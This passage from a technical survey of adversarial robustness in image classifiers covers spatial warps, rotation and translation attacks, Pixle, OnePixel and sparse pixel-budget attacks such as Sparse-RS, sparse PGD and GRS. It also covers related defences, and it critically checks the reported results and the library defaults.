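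The 2025 paper gives 0.05 as the bound from the original stAdv paper, but that paper sets no bound and uses 0.05 as the penalty weight τ. The formula in *MultiRobustBench* may help explain the mix-up, because it gives a weight of 0.05 when ε is 0.05. A reader who sees "stAdv, 0.05" therefore has to check whether the number is a bound or a penalty weight.

Published stAdv accuracies are likely to be looser upper bounds on robust accuracy than the L-infinity figures printed next to them, because the stAdv search is more limited. Both benchmarks by Dai and colleagues use attacks from AutoAttack for the L2 and L-infinity budgets, but they run stAdv as a single search of 20 steps. A smoothness penalty can also keep the search from finding a rougher flow field that would have caused an error within the cap.

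### Rotation and translation

An attacker can also rotate or shift the whole image. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image width, or three pixels on CIFAR-10. The attacker chooses only three numbers, which are the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts.

Every rotation is a flow field, but a 30-degree rotation moves the corner of a CIFAR-10 image by about 11 pixels, far beyond any cap in the table above. People can easily see a change this large, so the attack tests whether a classifier copes with an object at an unusual angle rather than whether it resists an invisible change.

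With so few parameters, an evaluator can try a grid that spans the whole range. Engstrom and colleagues used 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, for 775 combinations. They compared the grid with 200 steps of gradient search and with the most harmful of ten random transformations. The figures are percentages of images still classified correctly.

| Network | Unaltered | Gradient search | Worst of ten random | Grid |
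|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.31 | 79.84 | 73.32 | 26.02 |
| MNIST, L-infinity training | 98.65 | 81.23 | 51.18 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.62 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity training | 80.21 | 33.24 | 19.38 | 6.02 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 75.96 | 63.12 | 47.83 | 31.42 |

Ten random guesses beat 200 gradient steps on every network. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, gradient search overstated robustness by almost 60 points, although the network had no defence and no obvious gradient masking. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift and found many small peaks, and a gradient search stops at the nearest one. On MNIST, they also found large flat regions.

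L-infinity training gave little or no protection. On MNIST it lowered accuracy under the grid to 1.20%, compared with 26.02% after ordinary training. The errors also don't come from image content being pushed out of the frame. When Engstrom and colleagues put a black border around the CIFAR-10 images so that nothing was lost, the grid still reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 6.55%.

These results cast doubt on a later claim by Dai and colleagues that global warps, including rotation, are much easier to resist than stAdv. They left these warps out of the *MultiRobustBench* rankings for that reason, but they had searched for them with PGD, the kind of search that failed here. They also set different limits on the warps, so the warps may really be weaker at those settings, but without a grid or random search we can't tell how much of the apparent weakness comes from the search.

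Gradient search seems to work better on flow fields. Zhang and Wang found that a few steps caused many errors and that more steps caused more, possibly because a flow field allows thousands of small adjustments, so a search that can't improve one displacement can improve another. But a grid search over 2,048 numbers is infeasible, so we can't use one to check what the gradient search missed.

Defences against rotation and translation are simple and fairly effective. Adding random rotations and shifts to the training images raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the grid from 2.80% to 58.90%. Training on the most harmful of ten random transformations raised it to 69.17%. The best result, 81.52%, came from combining this second method, over a slightly wider range of transformations, with a vote among the network's predictions on several randomly transformed copies of each image. On ImageNet, the same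 combination reached only 56%.

### Joint spatial and pixel attacks

An attacker who may move pixels may also be able to add noise. Zhang and Wang combined the two by warping the image x with a flow field ω and then adding a perturbation δ:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = T(x, \omega) + \delta$$

Here T is the warp, the flow field has a budget of 0.3 pixels, and the noise has the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. At each step, the attack updates the flow field, recomputes the image, and then updates the noise. When it updated both from a single gradient, training on the resulting images gave worse protection, perhaps because the two changes interfered with each other.

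Zhang and Wang also used this attack for adversarial training. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, for networks trained with several attack steps per image. All the test attacks took 20 steps.

| Trained on | Unaltered | Noise (PGD) | Spatial | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Noise | 85.7 | 44.9 | 45.6 | 11.6 |
| Spatial changes | 91.0 | 18.7 | 70.8 | 13.4 |
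| Joint changes | 76.4 | 50.4 | 60.2 | 29.6 |

The network trained on noise looks equally robust to noise and to movement, with about 45% accuracy under each, but its accuracy falls to 11.6% under the joint attack. The joint attack can use the full noise budget and the full movement budget on the same image, so its threat model is wider than the union of the two separate ones, and running each attack separately on the original image can't measure robustness to it. Engstrom and colleagues saw a similar effect with rotations, where the accuracy losses from noise and from movement roughly added up.

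Joint training raised accuracy under the joint attack from 11.6% to 29.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by more than nine points. Zhang and Wang reported much higher accuracy with a method that needs less computation and uses a single attack step per training image: 92.1% on unaltered images, 64.0% under noise, 68.0% under spatial changes and 53.1% under the joint attack.

The paper's further tests show that some of these figures are too high. When PGD ran for 100 steps instead of 20, accuracy under noise alone fell from 64.0% to 52.7%. A joint attacker can always leave the pixels where they are and only add noise, so the true accuracy under the joint attack can't exceed 52.7% either. The reported 53.1% is therefore slightly too high, and the 20-step joint attack must have missed some errors. On a variant of the method, FGSM even raised accuracy, from 91.8% to 95.5%. The results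 for networks trained with several steps are safer evidence.

### Later attacks and defences

Newer spatial attacks need less access to the model. *STBA* (Liu, Lam and colleagues, 2024) describes a black-box attack that splits an image into a blurred version and the remaining fine detail, and warps only the detail. The attack tries batches of random flow fields and uses the classifier's scores to estimate which direction causes more harm. The cap on displacement starts low and rises during the search. In most of the paper's tests, the attack succeeded on nearly 100% of images within 1,000 queries against ordinary networks and 10,000 against adversarially trained ones. Competing black-box attacks mostly stayed below 90% and 70%, respectively.

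The result again shows that training against noise leaves spatial weaknesses, and that finding them doesn't require gradients. It is weaker evidence about the relative strength of the attacks, because a cap on displacement isn't equivalent to a cap on noise. STBA is also not purely spatial, since adding shifted detail to an unshifted background can produce values that no nearby pixel had.

*SRAW-Attack* (2026) applies the idea to classifiers of radar images. The attacker moves a limited set of control points, and a thin-plate spline, the mathematical model of a bent metal sheet, smoothly shifts the rest of the image. The attacker therefore has far fewer numbers to choose than with a displacement for every pixel.

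On the defence side, Dai and colleagues improved resistance to stAdv in 2025 without training on spatial attacks. Besides ordinary adversarial training, they penalised the distance that an attack could move the network's logits:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\tilde{x} \in C(x)} \lVert z(\tilde{x}) - z(x) \rVert_2\Big]$$

Here z(x) is the list of logits for image x, C(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attack may use, and the expectation is the average over the training images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on L2 attacks had 2.08% accuracy under stAdv. Adding the penalty raised this to 48.23% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.17% to 89.43%. Further training on stAdv raised accuracy under that attack to 61.5%.

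An increase from 2% to 48% without any spatial training is surprising enough to need a stronger check than 20 steps of one attack. Penalties on logits have produced misleading robustness results before. Logit squeezing, for example, held up far better against one run of PGD than against Square Attack. The 2025 network shows no direct sign of gradient masking, and its L2 accuracy was measured with the full AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack. Still, a gradient-free spatial attack such as STBA would be the natural test of the 48.23% result.

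Spatial training has also spread to segmentation, where a model outlines objects instead of naming them. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) describes a network that learns to deform training images to cause errors. Moving an object also moves its correct outline, so the method applies the same flow field to the image and the outline. It also subtracts the average displacement, which removes shifts of the whole image and leaves only local warping. stAdv's penalty does not prevent such shifts, because it is zero when every pixel moves by the same amount.

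Spatial robustness has been proved only for small changes. Ruoss and colleagues produced the first certificates against general flow fields. They compute the range of values each pixel can take and use the limit γ to exclude combinations that no smooth field could create. *DeformRS* (2021) instead adds random displacements and certifies the most common prediction. It reached 60% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2 pixels, but that radius limits the L2 length of the whole flow field, so if all 1,024 pixels shift together, the certificate covers a shift of at most a sixteenth of a pixel.

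## How does Pixle fool a classifier by moving pixels?

stAdv can move every pixel in an image by a small distance. Pixle moves a few pixels a long way. Pomponi, Scardapane and Uncini (2022), in *Pixle*, describe a black-box attack that copies small groups of pixels to other places in the same image until the classifier makes an error. A dark pixel from a bird's eye may land in bright sky, where it changes the colour values by most of their range. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 forbids even one such change. In the paper's most striking example, overwriting a single pixel in a photograph of an indigo bunting made an ImageNet network label it a vase.

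### Copying a patch

Pixle makes and tests one candidate image at a time:

1. It picks a random rectangle of neighbouring pixels, called the patch.
2. It chooses a destination for each pixel in the patch. In the main experiments the destinations are random, so the copies scatter across the image.
3. It overwrites each destination with the colour of its source pixel.
4. It submits the result to the classifier and reads the probability of the true class.

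Write P for the set of positions in the patch and m(i, j) for the destination of the pixel at (i, j). The candidate x′ then satisfies

$$x'_{m(i,j)} = x_{i,j} \quad \text{for every } (i,j) \in P$$

and all other pixels keep their values. The source pixels stay where they are. (One formula in the paper changes the source positions instead, but the text and both algorithms overwrite the destinations.) The copied colours always come from the original image x, even late in the search, so Pixle never introduces a colour that the photograph didn't already contain.

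Pomponi and colleagues also describe a variant that swaps each source pixel with its destination, so the altered image has the same pixels as the original in a different order. A swap changes up to twice as many pixels as a copy, and they suggest the variant for attackers who care more about speed than about staying close to the original. They report no separate results for it.

### Two ways to search

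The main version of Pixle works in rounds, which the paper calls restarts. In each round, it tries up to 50 patches on the same starting image and keeps only the one that most lowers the true class's probability. The next round starts from the resulting image, so the changes accumulate. In PGD, by contrast, a restart goes back to a new random point near the original image.

The simpler, iterative version keeps every patch that lowers the probability. Suppose a network gives a photograph a 90% probability of "cat", and the first three candidate patches change that to 85%, 93% and 60%. The restart version discards the first two and may keep the third. The iterative version keeps the first immediately and tries the next patches on top of it, so it might never get the third candidate's result.

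Pomponi and colleagues suggest that the iterative version could need fewer queries but might get stuck. On a CIFAR-10 network, with one-pixel patches and up to 10,000 iterations, it fooled the classifier on 94.3% of images and used 697 queries on average. The restart version reached 95.5% with 50 restarts, used 170 queries on average, and changed fewer than half as many pixels.

### OnePixel and ScratchThat

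Pomponi and colleagues compared Pixle with two earlier black-box attacks that also change few pixels. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, fixed the number of pixels in advance, at one, three or five, and searched for the best positions and colours. Each candidate in their attack, OnePixel, is a list of five numbers per pixel: two coordinates and three colour values. The search method is differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones by combining three old ones:

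$$c_{\text{new}} = c_1 + 0.5\,(c_2 - c_3)$$

A new candidate replaces its parent only if it does better. With 400 candidates and up to 100 generations, one run can take about 40,000 queries.

Su and colleagues reported that changing one pixel fooled three CIFAR-10 networks on 64% to 72% of images. Those figures come from a Kaggle version of the test set, which includes rotated, blurred and otherwise damaged images. On the original test set, in a more restricted attack scenario, the rates were 23% to 35%. On AlexNet, an older ImageNet network, the rate was 16%. Researchers have since tried one-pixel attacks in many other settings, including cancer diagnosis and facial expression recognition (*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, 2026).

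ScratchThat, introduced in *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks* (Jere, Rossi and colleagues, 2019), draws scratches on an image. It also uses differential evolution, but each candidate describes a straight line or a smooth curve. A single-colour curve takes ten numbers to describe, compared with 25 for five separate pixels, so ScratchThat can alter more pixels while searching over fewer numbers. Its scratches led a Microsoft captioning service to describe a passenger jet in a cloudy sky as people flying kites.

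The 97% and 99% success rates in the ScratchThat abstract come from tests in which the scratches could have colour values outside the range that an image file can hold. With valid colours, one curve covering about 4% of the image made a CIFAR-10 network choose a particular wrong label on 66% of images, and three curves covering about 7% did so on 92%.

### Results on undefended networks

Pomponi and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each of three data sets. The table shows the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded and the average number of pixels that the two stronger attacks changed. OnePixel could change up to five pixels.

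| Network | OnePixel | ScratchThat | Pixle | Pixels, ScratchThat | Pixels, Pixle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 64.7 | 99.7 | 100 | 38.3 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 84.5 | 99.3 | 100 | 27.6 | 20.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 47.7 | 82.6 | 98.0 | 175.2 | 155.7 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 31.9 | 81.8 | 99.0 | 143.0 | 98.5 |

Pixle needed an average of 119 queries on the CIFAR-10 ResNet and 341 on the ImageNet ResNet-50. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, Pixle succeeded on at least 99.6% of images, while ScratchThat succeeded on 70% to 77%. Pixle also did well in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, where OnePixel mostly failed.

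These results show that ordinary networks are very easy to fool with colours already in the image. They are weaker evidence that Pixle searches better than OnePixel, because OnePixel was limited to five pixels while Pixle could use as many as it needed.

The paper may also overstate how many queries OnePixel needs. With its settings of 100 candidates and 50 generations, a full run takes 5,100 queries, including the initial population. The results table lists an average of 5,100 for five of the six networks, including the one on which OnePixel fooled 84.5% of images. OnePixel therefore seems to have run to the end every time, although Pomponi and colleagues say that every attack stopped at its first success.

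### Larger patches, fewer queries

Larger patches make Pixle faster but less sparse. The next table shows per-image averages for three patch sizes on two of the networks.

| Network | Patch | Success (%) | Queries | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 1 × 1 | 100 | 314 | 6.9 |
| | 3 × 3 | 100 | 119 | 26.8 |
| | 5 × 5 | 100 | 78 | 51.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1 × 1 | 94.5 | 1,417 | 28.9 |
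| | 3 × 3 | 98.0 | 341 | 155.7 |
| | 5 × 5 | 99.5 | 223 | 286.2 |

The CIFAR-10 numbers follow almost directly from the algorithm. Each round of up to 50 queries adds at most one patch. An average of 119 queries means that a typical search ends in its third round, and three patches of nine pixels make 27 pixels. With single-pixel patches, 314 queries means about seven rounds and about seven pixels.

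Some of the ImageNet ResNet-50 results do not fit the same arithmetic. An average of 341 queries allows fewer than eight rounds on average, or about 70 pixels with 3-by-3 patches, but the paper reports 155.7 pixels. The 5-by-5 result has the same problem, but the single-pixel result fits. Either some of the figures are wrong or the settings differed from those in the paper, so the 155.7 is best treated as approximate.

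### Where the copies land

Pixle can choose which pixel to overwrite in five ways, one of which is at random. The similarity mapping overwrites the pixel most like the source pixel, and the distance mapping overwrites the pixel least like it. Each also has a randomised version, which favours such pixels but doesn't always choose them.

On the CIFAR-10 VGG11, the strict distance mapping succeeded on 17.6% of images, after an average of 8,297 queries, while the strict similarity mapping succeeded on 96.5%. Pomponi and colleagues explain that fixed destinations restrict the search too much. With the distance mapping, nearly every dark pixel in an image has the same brightest pixel as its opposite, so most of the copies land on a few spots.

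The two randomised versions reached 99.3% and 99.1%, which is surprisingly close given that one favours pixels of different colour and the other pixels of similar colour. The code in Torchattacks, a widely available library of attacks, suggests a possible reason. It turns the colour differences into probabilities with a softmax. Because the differences are at most 1, the most different pixel is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely to be chosen as the least different one. In the similarity version, the probabilities are even closer to equal. If Pomponi and colleagues used the same weighting, both versions chose pixels almost uniformly at random.

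### The missing pixel budget

Pixle has no explicit limit on the number of pixels it may change. It stops when the classifier makes an error or when it runs out of rounds. With the paper's settings, 100 rounds of 3-by-3 patches can overwrite up to 900 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. The 100% success rate therefore shows that every test image had an adversarial example that changed at most 900 pixels, but not that 27 pixels are enough for every image.

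The number of changed pixels varied widely, with an average of 26.8 and a standard deviation of 22.8. Fewer changes can be enough, since single-pixel patches fooled the same network on every image with about a quarter as many. Pixle stops at its first success and doesn't undo unnecessary changes.

Without a budget, the measured robust accuracy depends on how long the search runs. On the CIFAR-10 VGG11, with single-pixel patches, 4.5% of the initially correct images were still classified correctly after 50 restarts, 1.8% after 100, 0.3% after 250 and 0% after 500. A longer search tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy, but here it also widens the threat model, because every extra round permits another changed pixel. A lower score could therefore come from the more thorough search or from the extra pixels it may change.

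These results still give an upper bound on robust accuracy at a fixed budget of k pixels. Each round changes at most one pixel, so 50 rounds change at most 50, and the network's robust accuracy at k = 50 is at most 4.5% on these images. With larger patches, an evaluator can save the finished images and count only the successes that changed k pixels or fewer. Both bounds are valid but probably loose, because Pixle wasn't designed to make the best use of k pixels and can't choose new colours. Attacks such as Sparse-RS fix the number of pixels before the search begins.

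### The Torchattacks defaults

An evaluator who runs Pixle from Torchattacks without changing its settings runs a very different attack from the one in the paper.

| Setting | Paper's main tests | Torchattacks default |
|---|---|---|
| Patch side, in pixels | 3 | Random, 2 to 10 |
| Restarts | 100 | 20 |
| Candidates per restart | 50 | 10 |
| Most candidates per image | 5,000 | 200 |
| Most pixels overwritten | 900 | 2,000 |

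The library's version tries at most 4% as many candidates, but a typical patch has about four times as many pixels. It could in theory overwrite up to 2,000 pixels, nearly twice the number in a CIFAR-10 image. Whether these differences make the attack stronger or weaker probably depends on the network. A few large patches may be enough to fool a vulnerable network, but 200 candidates may be too few for a more robust one. Two papers that report "accuracy under Pixle" may therefore have measured quite different things.

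Torchattacks' defaults for OnePixel are even weaker. They allow one pixel, a population of 10 and 10 steps, which comes to roughly a hundred queries, compared with up to 40,000 in Su and colleagues' tests.

The Torchattacks code for Pixle also departs from the published algorithm in smaller ways. If no candidate in the first round lowers the true class's probability, the published algorithm leaves the image unchanged, but Torchattacks keeps the last candidate it tried. The similarity and distance mappings also appear to swap row and column when they write a pixel, so the copy lands at the intended position reflected across the image's diagonal. This error isn't noticeable with the default random mapping, because a random position with its coordinates swapped is still random.

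Very large logits can undermine both Pixle and PGD, although Pixle uses no gradients. If the probabilities are in single precision, a patch that reduces the true class's lead in logits from 40 to 20 appears to have no effect, because the stored probability is 1 both before and after. On such a network, the Torchattacks version would keep adding random patches whether or not they helped.

### Later tests

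*Rearranging Pixels Is a Powerful Black-Box Attack* (Pomponi, Dántoni and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to infrared images. Another group's paper, *Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks* (Song, Ko and Jung, 2024), tested Pixle on six undefended ImageNet networks, with 1,000 correctly classified images for each. Pixle succeeded on 89.1% of images for the easiest network to fool and 51.4% for the hardest, a vision transformer called ViT-B. Pomponi and colleagues had reported success rates of 98% and 99% on their two ImageNet networks.

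Different networks explain part of the gap, but the search limits probably differed too. On ViT-B, Pixle failed on 48.6% of images and used 728 queries on average. If each failure had used the full 5,000 queries, the average would have been above 2,400 from the failures alone. Song and colleagues must therefore have stopped Pixle earlier or left the failures out of the average.

Their own attack trains a small network to choose pixels, then sets those pixels to extreme values. It succeeded on more images than Pixle against all six networks and changed less of each image. On ViT-B its success rate was 64.1%, so Pixle had failed to find adversarial examples that exist for at least an eighth of the images.

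Song and colleagues also tested a vision transformer with adversarial training. Pixle succeeded on 34.0% of the images, using 1,912 queries and changing 780 colour values on average. That is about 260 pixels, since they seem to count each pixel's three colour values separately (they list five-pixel OnePixel attacks as 15). On ViT-L, an undefended transformer, Pixle succeeded on 66.4% with fewer queries and fewer changes. Adversarial training appears to make the attack harder, though the two networks differ in more than their training. Pixle's 42.5% success rate on a second network is harder to interpret, because Song and colleagues call that network adversarially trained but cite a paper that is mainly about how well classifiers handle images unlike their training data.

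They also compare their attack with white-box attacks on the adversarially trained transformer. They calculate that their attack lowers its accuracy from 69.10% to 37.11%, close to the 37.96% that others measured under 20 steps of PGD and the 34.62% under AutoAttack. They conclude that a black-box pixel attack can be nearly as effective as white-box attacks. The same calculation gives 45.6% for Pixle. But PGD and AutoAttack had to keep within a norm budget, while the pixel attacks could make changes of any size and had no fixed pixel count. A longer search would have lowered the figures for both pixel attacks, so the near match with PGD depends on when the search stopped.

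## How is robustness measured when only a fixed number of pixels may change?

Pixle changes more pixels the longer it searches, so its success rate doesn't give robust accuracy at any particular budget. The alternative is to fix the number of pixels in advance. The attacker may change at most k pixels, each to any colour that an image file can hold. If x is the original image and x_i the colour of its pixel i, the permitted images are

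$$B_k(x) = \big\{\, x' \in [0,1]^{3N} : \; |\{\, i : x'_i \neq x_i \,\}| \le k \,\big\}$$

where N is the number of pixels. Researchers often use k = 20 for CIFAR-10, about 2% of the image, and k = 50 for ImageNet, about 0.1%.

Some papers limit the number of colour values that may change instead of the number of pixels, which is stricter for the same k. On one ImageNet network, robust accuracy under the same attack was 1.8% when 50 pixels could change and 7.2% when 50 colour values could change.

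### Why the search is hard

There are far too many sets of pixels to try them all. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, count about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose five pixels from a 28-by-28 image. For 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, the number is above 10⁴¹.

PGD is also poorly suited to a pixel budget because the set of permitted images isn't convex. In a convex set, such as the one under an L-infinity budget, every image on the straight line between two permitted images is also permitted. Suppose k = 1, and one altered image turns pixel A from black to white while another does the same to pixel B. The image halfway between them changes both pixels to grey, so it breaks the budget. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, describe the permitted set as a union of flat pieces, one for each choice of k pixels.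 For a three-pixel greyscale image with k = 2, the set consists of three planes that cross at the original image.

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) describes an early attack, PGD₀, which takes an ordinary gradient step and then projects the result back onto the pixel budget. This undoes the step at all but k pixels, and the search easily gets stuck.

The other difficulty is the size of each change. A gradient predicts the effect of a small change, but here a pixel can go from black to white in one step. Let m be the margin, the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, so that the attack succeeds when m falls below zero. If g_i is the gradient of m for pixel i's three colour values and v is the change to them, the predicted effect is the product ⟨g_i, v⟩. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a November 2026 study of pixel attacks,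 bounds the error of this prediction:

$$\big|\Delta m - \langle g_i, v\rangle\big| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_i \|v\|_2^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{3}{2}\lambda_i$$

Here λ_i is an upper bound on how fast the gradient changes with the pixel's colour. The predicted effect grows in proportion to the size of the colour change, but the error bound grows with the square of that size. Increasing the change from 8/255 to the full range multiplies the predicted effect by about 32 and the error bound by about 1,000.

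The study also measured the correlation, partway through an attack, between the predicted and true effects of changing one more pixel. It was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks, where the size of the predicted effect was therefore almost useless.

### Sparse-RS

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, avoided both difficulties by using no gradients. Like Square Attack, their attack is a random search:

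1. Choose k pixels at random and set each of their colour values to 0 or 1. Each pixel becomes black, white or one of six pure colours.
2. Restore some of these pixels to their original colours, and change the same number of other pixels to random extreme colours.
3. Keep the new image only if it lowers the margin. Otherwise, go back to the previous one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, swapping fewer pixels as the search goes on.

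Every candidate uses the whole budget, and none exceeds it, so the search needs no projection.

On an ImageNet VGG network at k = 50, Sparse-RS reduced accuracy to 1.8%, while PGD₀, which had full access to the gradients, reduced it to 13.0%. On a ResNet-50, the figures were 4.2% and 18.8%. These networks had no defence to mask their gradients, so the gap reflects how poorly PGD₀ suits a pixel budget more than it reflects gradient masking.

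### Sparse PGD and sparse-AutoAttack

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, made gradients more useful by splitting the perturbation into two parts:

$$\delta = p \odot m, \qquad m \in \{0,1\}^{N}, \quad \sum_i m_i \le k$$

The array p holds a colour change for every pixel, and the mask m (not the margin here) selects the k pixels where the change applies. The attack updates p with the sign of the gradient, as PGD does. Because the mask contains only zeros and ones, small steps can't improve it directly, so the attack keeps a continuous score for every pixel, adjusts the scores by gradient ascent, and sets the mask to 1 for the k highest. If the mask stays the same for three iterations without success, the attack draws new random scores.

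Sparse PGD has two versions. The projected version updates colours only at the pixels currently in the mask. The unprojected version updates colours at every pixel, so a pixel that enters the mask later may already have a harmful colour. Each version does better on some networks.

Zhong and Liu combined both versions with Sparse-RS in sparse-AutoAttack, which runs the unprojected version, then the projected one, then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 iterations each. As in AutoAttack, each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to fool, and the result is union robust accuracy. Zhong and Liu left out AutoAttack's adaptive step size, momentum and DLR loss because none of them helped with a pixel budget.

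Measured robustness depends strongly on k, the number of pixels the attack may change. Gowal and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against L-infinity attacks. Under sparse-AutoAttack, its accuracy was 44.3% when five pixels could change, 23.6% with ten and 0.7% with thirty.

### Sparse adversarial training

Zhong and Liu also used sparse PGD for adversarial training, with 20 attack steps per batch of images and a larger pixel budget than in testing. They call the plain version sAT and the TRADES-based version sTRADES. Under sparse-AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at k = 20, an ordinary network had 0.0% accuracy, the sAT network had 36.2% and the sTRADES network had 61.7%.

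A network trained against PGD₀, a weaker attack, scored 56.0% under PGD₀ but 2.4% under sparse-AutoAttack. The first score was misleading because training had made the network robust to PGD₀'s search method, but not to 20-pixel changes in general.

Training fails even more sharply when it uses only one attack step to save time. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained a network this way with sparse PGD. It correctly labelled 77.5% of unaltered images, 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, and 0.0% under sparse-AutoAttack. They attribute this failure to the one-step attack's choice of pixels rather than the size of its changes. Scaling the changes down never brought accuracy below 69.1%, and sparse-AutoAttack chose very different pixels.

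The remedy combines less certain training labels, a loss that also counts unaltered images, and random noise. With one attack step, it reached 63.0% accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack after 50 minutes of training, while the original sTRADES network took five and a half hours to reach 61.7%. However, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.8% to 82.5% with the faster method.

### Keeping only the changes that help

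The two kinds of attack in sparse-AutoAttack are weaker on different networks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that the two versions of sparse PGD left between 75% and 84% of images unbroken on the sAT and sTRADES networks, while Sparse-RS left 35% on sAT and 61% on sTRADES. Testing with only sparse PGD would have overstated the sAT network's robustness by 40 points. On XCiT, a robust ImageNet transformer, sparse PGD was the stronger attack, leaving 30.5% of images unbroken at k = 50, compared with 40.3% for Sparse-RS.

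The study explains the difference by separating each attack into a method for proposing changes and a rule for accepting them. Sparse PGD uses the gradient to propose changes and accepts all of them, even if the loss gets worse. This works when the gradient is informative. But on the sAT and sTRADES networks, the gradient ranked candidate pixels slightly worse than chance, and sparse PGD had no way to reject the bad ones. Sparse-RS ignores the gradient and rejects changes that don't help, so a misleading gradient can't hurt it. On networks like XCiT, however, using the gradient would have saved many queries.

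A simplified example shows how much the acceptance rule can matter. An image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of which help the attacker. The attack changes 20 pixels and succeeds if at least ten of them are helpful. The gradient doesn't indicate which pixels are helpful.

Suppose first that the attack accepts every step. Each set of 20 pixels it reaches is then no better than a blind guess, and the chance that it contains ten helpful pixels is at most

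$$\binom{20}{10}\left(\frac{50}{1024}\right)^{10} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-8}$$

The attack needs about 70 million steps.

Now suppose that the attack swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps the swap only if the loss improves. With j helpful pixels already in the set, a swap improves the loss if it removes one of the 20 − j unhelpful pixels and adds one of the 50 − j helpful pixels outside. The probability is

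$$p_j = \frac{20-j}{20}\cdot\frac{50-j}{1004}$$

The first helpful pixel takes about 20 attempts on average, the tenth about 45, and all ten about 300 in total. The second attack is much faster because it keeps each helpful pixel it finds, while the first has to find all ten at once. Croce and colleagues had already derived a formula of the same form for Sparse-RS on a linear classifier.

The 70 million steps describe an extreme case. Most gradients carry some information, and sparse PGD could not have beaten Sparse-RS on XCiT otherwise.

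### Gradient-guided Random Search

The new attack in the study, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses the gradient to propose changes and the loss to accept them. It starts from k random pixels with random colours, and each step works as follows:

1. Use the gradient to estimate how much each unchanged pixel would help if the attack changed it, and how much each changed pixel is helping now.
2. Draw some pixels to add, favouring those with high estimates, and the same number to drop, favouring those that seem to help least.
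3. Set each colour value of an added pixel to 0 or 1, whichever the sign of the gradient favours.
4. Run the network on the new image and keep it only if the loss has improved.
5. If it hasn't, don't propose the same pixels again until the attack accepts a change. (The attack clears this list early if too few pixels are left.)

The draw in step 2 follows the estimates only loosely. If a pixel's estimate is z standard deviations above the average, its chance of being drawn is proportional to exp(z/T). For added pixels T is 4, so a pixel two standard deviations above the average is only 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For dropped pixels T is 1, so the same difference makes a pixel 7.4 times as likely to be dropped.

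The values of T differ because the gradient estimates are more reliable for pixels already in the set than for pixels to add. On two robust ImageNet networks, the gradient predicted that the top 0.1% of pixels to add would lower the margin, but on average they raised it. Across the four robust ImageNet networks, the estimates for pixels already in the set had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with the true effect, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for pixels to add.

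### Results against the ensemble

The study compared GRS with sparse-AutoAttack in 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. GRS was stronger or within one point in 17 of them. It was significantly stronger in eight and significantly weaker in one. The table lists the percentage of images still classified correctly in six of the settings. For sparse PGD, it gives the result of the better of the two versions.

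| Network | k | Sparse PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | Union of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity training (Gowal) | 20 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 training (Sehwag) | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 | 56.3 |
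| ImageNet, XCiT | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 23.4 |

GRS also needs less computation than the ensemble. The study counts 10,000 forward passes through the network as one unit, and a backward pass as two forward passes. GRS uses 3 units per image. Each version of sparse PGD also uses 3 and Sparse-RS uses 1, so the ensemble uses up to 7. GRS was 3.7 to 5.0 times as fast as the ensemble's members run in full, but part of that advantage comes from the slow published code for Sparse-RS.

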